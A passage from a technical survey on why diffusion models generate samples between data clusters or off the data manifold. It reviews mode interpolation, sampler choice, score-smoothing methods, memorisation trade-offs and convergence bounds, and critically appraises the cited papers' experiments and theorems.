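In two dimensions, the researchers arranged 25 clusters in a square grid. The extra samples lay along the lines between nearest neighbours and not along the diagonals, even when the grid was rotated. Plots showed that the learned score changed direction between clusters more gradually than the true score during roughly the last 20 of 1,000 denoising steps. When the researchers replaced the network with the true score and changed nothing else, the extra samples disappeared, which is the best evidence that the learned score is responsible.

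The evidence from images is less direct. Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 drawings that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated drawings repeated a shape. A drawing with two squares is not a pixel-by-pixel average of valid drawings, so they proposed that the interpolation takes place in the network's internal representation. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of that representation, drawings with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom. t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot is only weak evidence for the idea.

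They also used mode interpolation to explain why a model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some with missing or extra fingers. Nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so this explanation can't be confirmed by comparing the learned score with the true one, as it was for Gaussian clusters. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, describe the root causes of such errors as an open question. They estimated the number of independent directions in which a model could vary each of 128 generated hands, and found that malformed hands tended to have more. This fits mode interpolation, since interpolating between two clusters adds a direction that the data lack, but other errors could add directions too.

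### The sampler can leave the gap or get stuck in it

The same network can generate far more samples between clusters with one sampler than with another. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, trained a network on a grid of 25 clusters and generated 100,000 samples with each of two samplers. The deterministic sampler, DDIM, placed 7.8% of its samples between clusters, while the random sampler, DDPM, placed 0.5% there.

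At the midpoint between two equal clusters the score is zero, so a deterministic path that reaches it stays there. A path slightly to one side moves away, but slowly at first. The random sampler adds noise that moves samples off the midpoint, and the score then moves them towards a cluster. Ashiq and colleagues found that 9.9% of deterministic paths entered a wide region around a midpoint near the end of sampling, and about three quarters of those finished in the gap. For random paths, 4.2% entered the region, and about a tenth of those finished in the gap.

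The paper proves that deterministic paths can get stuck in the gap between clusters even with the exact score, and presents this as a mechanism that does not need smoothing. It also acknowledges that the exact score produces essentially no gap samples with either sampler, because paths almost never come close enough to a midpoint. In the two-cluster example, a deterministic path that follows the exact score ends in the gap only if it is within about two billionths of the midpoint at t = 0.01, because the exact score magnifies a tiny displacement from the midpoint about 2.4 billion times between there and zero noise. If the learned slope stopped increasing at t = 0.01, the magnification would be only about 7.7 times. A noticeable number of gap samples therefore requires an error in the score, and the sampler determines how many of them escape.

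Ashiq and colleagues found that the deterministic sampler left more samples in the gaps between clusters than the random one, even when they gave it more, smaller steps, so step size does not explain the difference. Adding a few random steps at the end reduced the number of samples in the gaps. The deterministic sampler also made more mistakes on pictures that should contain exactly three triangles.

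### Training a steeper score

Bhosale and colleagues first tested whether a smoother score produces more samples in the gaps between clusters. They used three clusters at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the same spacing as in the worked example. Both a stronger penalty on the network's weights and a smaller training set made the learned score smoother and put more samples in the gaps. Their main text gives the standard deviation of each cluster as 0.35, but the figure caption and the experimental set-up give 0.035. The smaller value must be right, because at 0.35 the clusters would merge into a single hump with no gaps.

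Both interventions change more than smoothness. For instance, a smaller training set also gives the network less information about where the clusters are. The results are therefore consistent with the smoothing explanation but do not rule out others.

To make the score steeper, Bhosale and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

1 / (‖J‖² + η).

J is the score's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, and η is a small constant. The penalty is large where the score is nearly flat, and its weight increases as the noise decreases. In the experiment with three clusters, the penalty lowered the share of samples outside the data's effective support from about 52 to 27 in a million. On a two-dimensional grid, the share fell only from 1.18% to 1.08%.

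The improvements on images were often much larger. The table shows the percentage of generated images that broke the rules of each dataset. A pixel model works on the image itself, and a latent model on a compressed version of it.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, pixel model | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards, pixel model | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Hands, pixel model | 23.3% | 5.2% |
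| Chess boards, pixel model | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Chess boards, latent model | 11.7% | 9.3% |

Each percentage comes from 600 images. That is plenty to establish the improvement on shapes, from 177 bad images to 18, but the difference in the last row is only about 14 images and could be chance. The result for hands depends on the baseline. In another experiment in the same paper, the rate was 11.0% with ordinary training and 5.0% with the penalty, a reduction of about half instead of three quarters.

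It is also unclear whether the penalty works on images by sharpening the flip between clusters. The full Jacobian of an image model is too large to compute, so Bhosale and colleagues replace it with −1/v for each pixel, where v is the variance that the network predicts for that pixel in the next denoising step. This substitute is always negative, whereas the slope across a gap is positive at the midpoint. Near the midpoint, the next step could lead towards either cluster, so the correct variance is relatively large and the substitute is close to zero where the true slope is steepest. The penalty also favours a smaller predicted variance, which reduces the fresh noise added during sampling and may explain part of the improvement.

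In the chess experiment, out of 190,000 generated boards, ordinary training produced 60,842 that were valid and absent from the training set. Learning the variance without the penalty raised this number to 69,950, and adding the penalty raised it to 77,421. Learning the variance alone therefore accounted for more than half of the gain.

For hands, Bhosale and colleagues report that hallucinations correlate with the error in the score (R² = 0.44), so the error accounts for less than half of the variation in a straight-line fit. The correlation is with total error, not smoothness. They had no true score for hands, so they estimated it from the noise they had added to the images, which makes their measure close to the ordinary training loss.

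### Sharpening during sampling

Other methods adjust the network's score during sampling without changing the network. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, subtract a small multiple of the score's second derivative. Just to the right of a midpoint between clusters, the learned score rises to a rounded peak, where its second derivative is negative, so the subtraction raises the peak. Just to the left, the score has a trough, which the subtraction deepens. Near the centre of a cluster, the score is almost a straight line, so the correction has almost no effect.

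With 100,000 samples, this correction reduced the number that fell in the gaps from 250 to 28 in one dimension and from 1,627 to 365 in two. On the shapes dataset, drawings with repeated shapes fell from 6.0% to 2.1%, but blank, mostly noisy images rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. The total share of invalid images barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so if we count all of them as hallucinations, the correction only replaced one kind with another. Chandran and colleagues call the method destructive and consider it less suitable for tasks such as designing new proteins, where uncertain regions may contain useful results.

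In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) argue for sharpening the score only in some directions. Interpolating between skin tones gives realistic new hands, but interpolating between finger positions may give a hand with the wrong number of fingers. At each step, their method uses a classifier to find the category that the unfinished image most resembles, then steers the image towards it. This removed 74% of the hallucinations on a dataset of shapes and 45% on one of hands. The score became steeper along a direction that changed one shape into another, but stayed the same along a direction that only moved a shape.

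Someone has to choose the categories, and the method can sharpen only the boundaries between them. However, it also corrected some malformed hands that did not lie between any two of the chosen categories, so selective sharpening does not fully explain its results.

### Does a steeper score produce more copies?

The example of eight training points on the circle showed that a network can make its score steeper by memorising as well as by separating real clusters. For a training set of two points a distance d apart, the formula for the slope between two clusters gives the empirical score a slope of d²/(4t²) − 1/t at their midpoint. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proves similar upper and lower bounds for a whole training set whose points are far enough apart.

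*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) studies memorisation through the score's Jacobian, the same matrix the penalty is meant to enlarge. Around a memorised training point, the score has large negative slopes in every direction.

Experiments on smoother scores point to the same conflict. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* reports that, with 3,200 training points from eight Gaussian clusters, a suitable penalty on the network's weights reduced copying and improved the fit to the data distribution. With 10,000 points, copying was less of a problem and a strong penalty did harm. Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer (2026), in *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics*, reduce copying with a sampler that in effect smooths the learned score along its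 path. Bhosale and colleagues also used a weight penalty, in their case to increase the number of gap samples. But none of these experiments counted copies and gap samples in the same models, so they do not show how much of one we must accept to reduce the other.

The chess boards come closest to a direct test. The penalty raised the number of new valid boards by about 11% over learning the variance alone, so the boards it corrected did not all turn into copies. But Bhosale and colleagues count a board as memorised only if it matches a training position exactly, so a board that differs from one only in the placement of a single pawn counts as new. They estimate that chess has around 10⁴⁴ valid positions, and the dataset contains 190,000, so a model could stay very close to its training set and almost never make an exact copy.

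On the other image datasets, they report a single score, FLD, which combines realism, variety and novelty, and calculate it only on images that pass the hallucination test. FLD improved in nearly every comparison, but greater realism could improve the score even if copying increased.

Neither Bhosale and colleagues nor Triaridis and colleagues could count hallucinations directly on ImageNet, so both use precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in the feature space of another network. Copying can raise precision, because copies lie very close to real images. In an experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* removed part of a trained network and retrained the rest. Copying fell from 74% to 69% of samples, and precision fell from 0.39 to 0.33. Recall, the share of real images that the generated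 ones cover, rose from 0.08 to 0.12.

Bhosale and colleagues report that their penalty raised both precision and recall on ImageNet, which is more reassuring than a rise in precision alone. They also compare their recall of 0.51 with 0.23 for the method of Triaridis and colleagues, and conclude that Triaridis's method loses variety. But they took the 0.23 from Triaridis's paper, which used a different base model, so the difference may not come from the sharpening method.

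Even the copying rates on CIFAR-10 are uncertain. A sample counts as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* says that such comparisons become unreliable on CIFAR-10 because it has so many training images, and describes measuring the trade-off at a realistic scale as an open problem.

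## How smoothing the score spreads samples along the manifold

New, realistic samples belong in the gaps between training points along the manifold. Smoothing the score can fill these gaps while adding almost no displacement off the manifold, whereas a kernel density estimate fills them only by blurring the training points in every direction. Smoothing the score is harmful when it fills the gap between two clusters that should stay apart.

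### Averaging the density or its logarithm

Take a Gaussian on a line with variance t. Shift one copy of it to the left by s and another to the right by s, then average the two. Averaging the densities gives a wider bump, or two separate bumps if s is large. Averaging the log-densities gives

½ · [ −(x − s)²/(2t) − (x + s)²/(2t) ] = −x²/(2t) − s²/(2t).

The last term does not depend on x, so normalising the density removes it and leaves the original Gaussian. The same happens with any random displacement of mean zero and variance σ². Averaging the density raises the variance from t to t + σ², while averaging the log-density leaves it at t.

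*Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) uses averaging over randomly displaced points as a simple model of what a network does to the empirical score. The distribution of the displacements is called the smoothing kernel. The paper's standard choice is a Gaussian kernel, whose standard deviation σ in each coordinate is the smoothing width. If the kernel is the same everywhere, averaging the score is equivalent to averaging the log-density, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average.

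### Why it works on a flat manifold

When the training points lie on a plane, the empirical score splits into two parts:

empirical score at x = (π(x) − x)/t + Σ wᵢ · (xᵢ − π(x))/t.

The first part is normal to the plane and pulls x back to its projection π(x). The second runs along the plane and pulls x towards individual training points. The weights wᵢ depend only on π(x), since the distance from x to the plane cancels.

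Smoothing averages the score over displacements ξ with mean zero. The normal part is linear in x, so the displacements cancel and it doesn't change. The tangential part is nonlinear and reverses direction between neighbouring training points, so averaging mixes the two directions and weakens the pull towards single points. Farghly and colleagues prove that smoothing in all directions therefore gives exactly the same density as smoothing only along the plane.

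Suppose the training points lie in a long row, 0.785 apart (the spacing of eight points around the unit circle), with 100 normal directions and t = 0.01. A smoothing width of 0.2 raises the density halfway between two neighbours from about 0.1% of the density at a training point to 18%, and a width of 0.3 raises it to 71%. Samples typically lie at distance 1 from the line with or without smoothing. A kernel density estimate needs a total variance of 0.077 to fill the gaps as well as the width of 0.3 does, which puts its samples about 2.8 from the line.

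The gaps reopen as the noise falls, because the remaining unevenness in the log-density grows as 1/t. With a width of 0.3, the density halfway between neighbours is 3% at t = 0.001 and about 10⁻¹⁵ at t = 0.0001. Smoothing at a fixed width therefore only delays the collapse onto training points. On a flat manifold we can compensate with a slightly wider kernel, since a width of 0.5 raises the halfway density at t = 0.0001 to 81%.

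These figures describe the density whose score is the smoothed score. Farghly and colleagues use this density as a stand-in for the sampler's output, but Yao and Paulin (2026) point out in *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* that a sampler does not generally produce it while the noise level keeps falling. To generate this density, a sampler must add enough corrector steps, which are extra random steps at a fixed noise level that let the samples settle.

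### What curvature changes

On a curved manifold, the normal part of the score is no longer linear, so averaging shifts it. Suppose the data fill the unit circle densely and the noise is very low. The log-density at distance r from the centre is then −(r − 1)²/(2t) plus a constant. Averaging the log-density with a narrow Gaussian kernel of width σ moves its peak inwards to a radius of about 1 − σ²/2. The peak is at 0.993 for σ = 0.12, 0.978 for σ = 0.2 and 0.81 for σ = 0.45. When σ exceeds about 0.63, the ring disappears and the density peaks at the centre.

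Yao and Paulin plotted the smoothed density for training points on a circle at widths of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.65, the last just past the threshold of 0.63. Too little smoothing left separate bumps at the training points, and too much collapsed the density towards their average. They restored the ring at all four widths by forcing the generated samples to keep the mean and covariance of the slightly blurred training set.

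Smoothing works well when the training points are close together compared with the manifold's radius of curvature. The width needed to fill the gaps is proportional to the spacing, but the inward shift is proportional to the square of the width. Eight points on the circle need a width of about 0.3, which moves the ring inwards by about 0.05. With twelve points, a width of 0.2 fills the gaps to about 87% at t = 0.01, and the shift is only 0.02. The shift also grows with the manifold's dimension. On a k-dimensional sphere of radius 1 it is about kσ²/2, so a width of 0.12 barely affects a circle but shifts a 30-dimensional sphere inwards by roughly 0.2.

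### The theorem for curved manifolds

Farghly and colleagues compare ordinary smoothing with an ideal version whose kernel moves points only parallel to the manifold. Nobody could build this ideal kernel without knowing the manifold, so it serves purely as a standard of comparison. Their main theorem assumes:

- the manifold is smooth and compact with reach τ, and the data density along it is at least c > 0;
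- no displacement changes a point's distance from the manifold by more than τ/96;
- the number of training points is above a stated minimum and the noise is below a stated maximum.

Let K be the root-mean-square change in distance that the kernel causes. Then, with high probability over the training set, the Rényi divergence between the two smoothed densities is at most

(K/τ) · max{ k + 1, (c²N)^(−1/k)/t },

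up to constants and logarithmic factors. Rényi divergences are a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound depends on the ambient dimension D only through K. Since K shrinks when the kernel already runs along the manifold, better-aligned kernels get a better guarantee.

The theorem's conditions are very strict. On the unit circle, no displacement may change the distance by more than about 0.01. A Gaussian kernel of any width violates this condition because its displacements can be arbitrarily long, so the theorem covers it only after we cut off the tails. With 100 normal directions, K is about 10σ, so the width σ can be at most about 0.001 for a manifold of reach 1.

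The theorem also requires an enormous number of training points. Its summary gives the minimum as roughly τ^(−2k), but the full formula in the proof contains a factor of 64^(2k). For uniform data on the unit circle, the full formula requires about 10¹⁰ points, with an average spacing of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which leaves hardly any gaps to fill. For a manifold of dimension 10, the factor 64^(2k) alone is about 10³⁶.

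A corollary bounds how far the smoothed samples lie from the manifold. For a certain distance m, the probability that a sample lies more than m + r from the manifold falls off like a Gaussian in r. But the bound on m includes K, which is also how far a kernel density estimate of the same width would move its samples, so the corollary cannot show that smoothing the score keeps samples closer to the manifold than blurring the density does. The flat case and the circle show the difference much more clearly.

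Another result gives a lower bound on the density at any point of the manifold, relative to the density at the nearest training point. The bound gets weaker as the noise falls, because the noise variance is in the denominator of a negative exponent. It therefore does not support Farghly and colleagues' conclusion that all points of the manifold receive similar density when the noise is small relative to the smoothing width. In the row of training points, the gaps empty at low noise, even though the smoothing width is then thirty times the noise's standard deviation.

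### Experiments with curves and images

The effect still appears in experiments with far wider kernels and far fewer points than the theorem allows. In a two-dimensional example, Farghly and colleagues raised the smoothing width from 0.02 to 0.12. At 0.02 the samples stayed close to the training points, and as the width grew they filled in more of the curve. A kernel density estimate on the same data quickly spread off the curve.

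For twelve evenly spaced points on the unit circle, the smoothed model's error in predicting 1,000 points on the true circle fell at first as smoothing filled the gaps, then rose as more smoothing moved the samples towards the centre.

The first image experiment used handwritten digits, which another network compressed to 32 numbers each. The training set was 100 images of the digit 4, and all 5,842 available 4s represented the manifold. Widening the kernel density estimate moved its samples away from the manifold as fast as from the training images. Samples from the smoothed score were sometimes closer to a 4 outside the training set than to any in it, and they still looked like 4s when decoded. By this measure, even a good 4 counts as off the manifold if it differs from all 5,842 images.

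In pixel space, the Gaussian kernel worked much less well. Farghly and colleagues built a closed curve of 64 by 64 images, each showing a soft bright spot at a different angle around a circle, and trained on 16 of them. With the Gaussian kernel, samples left the curve almost as fast as those of a kernel density estimate. A kernel that moved images only parallel to the curve kept samples much closer to it. Narrowing the spot makes the curve bend more sharply, and even this kernel then produced samples farther from the curve.

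They found the same pattern for a curve of handwritten digits, where wide Gaussian smoothing blurred the images. But they built the better kernel from the true manifold, including the parts between training images, so its success does not explain how a network could find the manifold by itself. Farghly and colleagues say that real networks would have to adapt implicitly, and that their architecture probably matters too.

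*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 and celebrity photographs. The generated faces combined features of several similar training images, but the standard measure of image quality got slightly worse in some settings. Smoothing worked better when the method compared images by features from another network instead of by pixels. The paper attributes this to lower curvature in feature space, which allows stronger smoothing before samples leave the manifold.

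### The kernel helps choose the manifold

A finite training set lies on many possible manifolds. Farghly and colleagues placed training points on a wavy circle and smoothed the score with different kernels. The samples fell on whichever curve the kernel followed, either the wavy circle or the plain circle underneath. Among ordinary Gaussian kernels, narrow ones kept the waves, wider ones kept only the circle, and very wide ones sent all the samples to the centre.

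A second theorem extends the comparison to any candidate manifold, whether or not the data lie on it. If the training points are within Δ of the candidate, the divergence is at most about

K(k + 1)/τ + KΔ/t + K²Δ²k/(τt).

A candidate manifold that follows every wave has Δ = 0 but a small reach τ, while the plain circle has a larger reach but does not fit the points exactly. At low noise the terms containing Δ are large, which favours a close fit. Farghly and colleagues argue that stronger smoothing shifts the balance towards flatter manifolds, as in the experiment. The argument is only suggestive, because a manifold with a small upper bound may not be the one that describes the samples best. They acknowledge that a full account would need a matching lower bound.

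Whether a sample is a hallucination therefore depends on which manifold we consider correct. Samples on the plain circle are off the manifold only if the waves are a real feature of the data distribution rather than an accident of the training set.

### The same smoothing can bridge clusters

Averaging the score affects a gap within a manifold in the same way as a gap between two clusters. At low noise, a Gaussian kernel merges two isolated training points into a single peak at their midpoint once its width exceeds about 0.4 times the distance between them. For the row of training points, filling the gaps to 71% took a width of about 0.38 times the spacing. So if two clusters are no farther apart than neighbouring points on the manifold, a kernel wide enough to fill the gaps in the manifold also joins the clusters.

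With the same kernel, the density halfway between two isolated points four times as far apart is still only about e⁻⁸⁶ of the density at either one, so smoothing barely fills the gap between them. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (2023) gives a related result for a sampler that estimates the smoothed score from a few random displacements. The estimated score points towards a weighted average of the centres of small groups of training points, with much more weight on tightly packed groups than on scattered ones.

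This protection requires dense data. In the earlier example of 50,000 training points on a manifold of dimension 10, a new data point is typically 1.25 from its nearest training point, although the data have a standard deviation of only 1 in each direction. Clusters would have to be considerably farther apart than 1.25 for the protection to hold. Yao and Paulin tested the sampler from *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* on 500 points from a checkerboard and from two spirals. As the smoothing width increased, its samples spread into the empty regions between the squares and between the spirals' arms.

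### Interpolation from a regularised network

So far the smoothing has been imposed by hand. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) derives it from a penalty on the weights of a small network. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In one dimension, such a network computes a function f made of straight pieces. Penalising the weights is essentially equivalent to penalising the function's total change of slope, ∫|f″|, a result Chen credits to Savarese and colleagues (2019).

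Take two training points at −1 and 1. At low noise, the empirical score is close to (1 − x)/t on the right and (−1 − x)/t on the left, with a steep jump at the midpoint. Chen replaces the jump with a gentle straight line that begins a distance δ from each training point (here δ is not the distance from the manifold):

smoothed score at x = δ/(1 − δ) · x/t, for |x| ≤ 1 − δ.

Closer to the training points and beyond them, smoothing leaves the score unchanged. Chen sets δ = κ√t, so κ is the number of standard deviations of noise that the exact part covers. Errors add to the loss only where noised training points land, so the network can flatten the score elsewhere with little increase in loss. At t = 0.01 with κ = 2, the total change of slope falls from 20,000 to 250, while the loss rises by about 0.009. Chen proves that, for any ε below 0.015, the smoothed score's total change of slope is within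 a factor of 1 + 8√ε of the smallest possible when the loss may exceed its minimum by at most ε. Small networks trained with a weight penalty learned functions very close to this smoothed score.

The deterministic sampler has an exact solution for this score. A sample within δ of a training point, or beyond it, ends on that point. A sample at x in the middle stretch ends at x/(1 − δ), so the stretch expands to fill the interval from −1 to 1. The output is a mixture of exact copies of the training points and new points with positive density everywhere between them.

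Chen's formulas also imply that new points are rare where the theorem applies. If the sampler starts from noised training points, a sample is new only if the noise moved it more than κ standard deviations towards the other point. The condition on ε requires κ to be at least about 1.9, so at most about 3% of samples are new. With κ = 0.5 the share would be about 31%, but the loss would be 14 times the theorem's limit.

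Corrector steps would remove even these new samples, because the density whose score is Chen's smoothed score is e^(κ/(2√t)) times as high at the training points as at the midpoint. At t = 0.0001 with κ = 2, that ratio is e¹⁰⁰. The deterministic sampler leaves samples between the training points because the noise level reaches zero before they can move to a peak. Farghly and colleagues assume enough corrector steps for samples to settle, so their account of how new samples arise is not interchangeable with Chen's.

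In higher dimensions, Chen's training points still lie on a line. The part of the score normal to the line is linear, so its slope never changes and the penalty does not affect it. The sampler therefore shrinks the distance to the line in proportion to √t, as it would without smoothing, while samples still spread along the line. Chen notes that capping the score's size or penalising its average length, instead of smoothing it, tends to weaken the normal part as well, which leaves samples scattered around the line.

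Chen trained two-layer networks, without any weight penalty, on evenly spaced points on a circle. Their samples lay close to the straight lines between neighbouring points, forming a regular polygon. With eight points, the middle of each side is 0.076 inside the circle, which would count as off the manifold with a tube radius of 0.05. With sixteen points, it is 0.019 inside. Chen also found samples between the training points on curved two-dimensional surfaces in up to 20 dimensions, though the evidence for this is mainly visual.

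### Trained networks do not learn an exact gradient

A larger network need not behave like a kernel or a two-layer network. In *Score-based generative models learn manifold-like structures with constrained mixing*, Wenliang and Moran (2023) took an image model trained on handwritten digits and computed the Jacobian of its score at 128 generated images and five noise levels. A singular value decomposition splits each Jacobian into pairs of directions, where moving the image along the first direction changes the score along the second. If the score is the gradient of some function, the Jacobian is symmetric and the two directions in each pair are identical or opposite.

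Where the score changed fastest, the paired directions were almost exactly opposite and the slopes were close to −1/t, the expected value for normal directions. Where it changed slowly, along the manifold, the paired directions did not match. In one pair, the first direction looked like the outline of a 5 and the second like the outline of a 6. The two sets of slow directions still spanned largely the same space, so the mismatch mostly moved images along the manifold rather than off it. Wenliang and Moran conclude that the network denoises accurately in normal directions, and that the field it uses to mix images along the manifold is not a gradient.

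This contrast can arise even if the network's errors are no larger along the manifold than across it. Suppose that in both cases, moving one unit in a first direction wrongly adds 1 to the score's component in a second, and moving one unit in the second wrongly subtracts 1 from the component in the first. In two normal directions at t = 0.01, where the correct slopes are −100, the pairs are still within 0.6 degrees of exactly opposite. In two tangential directions, where the correct slopes are zero, the same error leaves the pairs at right angles, because there is no correct slope to outweigh it.

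Other work confirms that learned scores are not exact gradients. Vuong, McCann and Santos (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, found that trained networks violate several constraints that any true score satisfies. In models of physical fields on a lattice, *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) found that the non-gradient part of the learned score was small but far above numerical error. *Score Shocks* (2026) points out that the true score is a gradient at every noise level, so the non-gradient part must come from the network's approximation. The empirical score is also a gradient, as is any average of it over a fixed kernel, so smoothing with a fixed kernel cannot fully describe what trained networks do.

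Non-gradient errors need not distort the distribution of samples, as Vuong and colleagues show and Khelifa and colleagues also found. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) proves that being a gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for exact sampling, but recommends it for inferring the manifold's local shape from the network. A network can also learn the exact gradient of the wrong density, so a test for non-gradient errors cannot establish that its samples are on the manifold or are new.

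## What convergence rates for the whole distribution imply

Many theorems about diffusion models bound the Wasserstein distance W between the distribution of the samples and the data distribution. A small W limits every kind of error, including samples off the manifold, but it limits copying only if W is small compared with the Wasserstein distance between the training set and the data distribution.

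### From Wasserstein distance to off-manifold probability

W is the average distance between samples and data points when they are paired as closely as possible. Every data point lies on the manifold, so a sample is never farther from the manifold than from its partner, and the samples' average distance from the manifold is at most W. If a share p of the samples lay more than δ away, this average would exceed pδ. Therefore

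probability of landing more than δ from the manifold ≤ W/δ.

With W = 0.01 and a tube of radius 0.05, at most 20% of the samples lie outside the tube. A model could come arbitrarily close to this limit by placing slightly under 20% of its samples just outside the tube and the rest correctly.

The bound is usually loose. In the flat example with 100 normal directions and t = 0.01, W is slightly above 1, so the bound allows about half of the samples to lie more than 2 from the manifold, while the true share is below 10⁻³⁴. A stronger distance, W_p, averages the p-th power of the distance between partners and then takes the p-th root. It gives the bound (W_p/δ)^p, so W₂ = 0.01 would limit the share outside the tube to 4%.

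A large W does not imply that samples are off the manifold. A model that always generates the same point of the unit circle has W = 1.27, although every sample is on the circle.

### Bounds that assume an accurate score

De Bortoli's *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis* gave the first bound on W for data on a manifold. It requires only that the data have compact support. Suppose the network's estimate of the expected clean point is off by at most about M, sampling starts at time T and ends at a small time ε, and the step sizes satisfy a condition controlled by h. For the simplest noise schedule, the bound is

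W ≤ C · [ e^(κ/ε) · (M + √h)/ε² + e^(κ/ε) · e^(−T) + √ε ],

where κ is the squared diameter of the data and C grows linearly with D. The last term comes from the leftover noise. The exponential factor appears because the score can push neighbouring paths apart between distant parts of the manifold, and the proof allows for the worst case.

This exponential factor makes the requirement on the network extreme. For data of diameter 1 and ε = 1/1024, De Bortoli's recipe for balancing the terms requires M to be below about 10⁻⁴⁵². A second theorem replaces the exponential with a power of 1/ε if the score's slope never exceeds a constant times 1/t. But De Bortoli notes that a smooth manifold can meet this condition only if it is convex. A circle does not meet it, because the score's slope at the circle's centre grows as 1/t².

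De Bortoli also extends the result to a finite training set. The proof bounds the distance from the samples to the training set, then adds the distance from the training set to the data. The second distance shrinks roughly as N^(−1/k). Because this argument measures success by closeness to the training set, a model that copies the training set perfectly does best. De Bortoli acknowledges that the result does not quantify how far samples differ from the training data.

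### How fast copies approach the data

When k is at least 3, the distance between N training points and the data distribution shrinks as N^(−1/k). It cannot shrink faster, because balls around the N training points cover only a small part of the manifold unless their radius is of order N^(−1/k). Most new data points are therefore at least about that far from every training point, and would have to move at least that far to match a copy, however the training points are weighted.

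For k = 1 the distance shrinks only as N^(−1/2), because a random training set has slightly too many points in some arcs and too few in others. For k = 2 the rate is the same up to a logarithmic factor.

Other methods can do better if the density along the manifold is smooth, because neighbouring training points then carry information about the gaps between them. If the density has α bounded derivatives and k is at least 3, the best possible rate is

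W ≈ N^(−(α+1)/(2α+k)).

This rate is minimax, meaning that no method has a faster rate on the hardest distribution in the class. The table shows the factor by which the number of training points must grow to halve W, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Manifold dimension k | Copying the training set | Best method, α = 1 | Best method, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64 | 25 |
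| 30 | about 10⁹ | about 66,000 | about 2,600 |

### Rates that depend on k

Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, showed that diffusion models can nearly attain the minimax rate. Their main result replaces k with D in the formula above, and they obtained a rate in k only for data on a flat subspace. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptivity of Diffusion Models to Manifold Structures*, extended the rate in k to curved manifolds. They assume that the manifold is compact and smooth with positive reach, and that the density on it stays above a positive constant.

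The exponent in these convergence rates does not depend on D, but the constant in front does. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis, 2024) gives this constant as D^(α+k/2), while Fu and colleagues list it as exponential in D. Even the smaller constant is D⁷, or about 10²⁴, for small colour images with k = 10 and α = 2.

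Azangulov and colleagues reduce the effect of D to logarithmic factors. The noise has D components, but its overlap with any direction between two points of the manifold depends on k and hardly on D. As in the calculation of the collapse time, the rest of the noise cancels when the denoiser weights the possible clean points. A noisy point therefore determines its clean original to within about √(tk), however large D is.

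The estimator picks some training points as centres and fits a small network around each, using only the few directions that nearby centres span. With 50,000 training points, k = 10 and α = 2, there are about 2,270 centres, ignoring logarithmic factors, or one for every 22 training points. Each local network has to fit many training points at once, so it cannot reproduce them individually. The proof also requires a very smooth manifold, with at least k(α+1)/(k−2) bounded derivatives when k is 3 or more, which is nine for k = 3 and α = 2.

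Two papers from 2026 obtain the same exponent with networks that receive the whole noisy image. Zhang and colleagues split the score by noise level. At high noise, they approximate it by a weighted sum of local pieces that pull towards nearby parts of the manifold. At low noise, they use the projection onto the manifold, with a correction for curvature. Reaching an approximation error of ε takes about ε^(−k/α) non-zero weights, times a power of D that depends on k and the curvature.

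Fu and colleagues argue that a generic network for the projection, like the one in Zhang's proof, may scale poorly with D. They instead build a network that starts from fixed anchor points on the manifold and repeatedly corrects its estimate of the nearest point. The dependence on D is then polynomial, with a degree that grows with k, provided that the manifold's geometry and the lower bound on the density do not deteriorate too quickly as D grows.

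Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, assume only that a sufficiently high moment of the data is finite, without requiring a manifold or a smooth density. They bound W_p for every p ≥ 1. For data on a compact manifold of dimension k, with k large enough compared with p, their rate is about N^(−1/k), the same as for copying the training data. They describe their bound as sharper than Tang and Yang's, but its rate is slower when the density is smooth. With k = 10 and α = 2, their rate is about N^(−0.10), compared with N^(−0.21) for Tang and Yang.

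| Work | Main conditions on the data | Rate | How D enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bortoli | Compact support, very accurate score | N^(−1/k), plus score and sampling errors | Linear factor on those errors |
| Tang and Yang | Smooth manifold, positive reach, density bounded below | N^(−(α+1)/(2α+k)) | D^(α+k/2) or exponential |
| Azangulov and colleagues | The same, with a smoother manifold | The same for k ≥ 3 | Logarithmic |
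| Zhang and colleagues | Smooth manifold, positive reach, density bounded below | The same | Polynomial, degree depends on k and curvature |
| Fu and colleagues | The same, with an infinitely differentiable manifold and k > 2 | The same | Polynomial, degree grows with k |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Finite moments | N^(−1/k) | Not in the exponent |

### Data that step off the manifold

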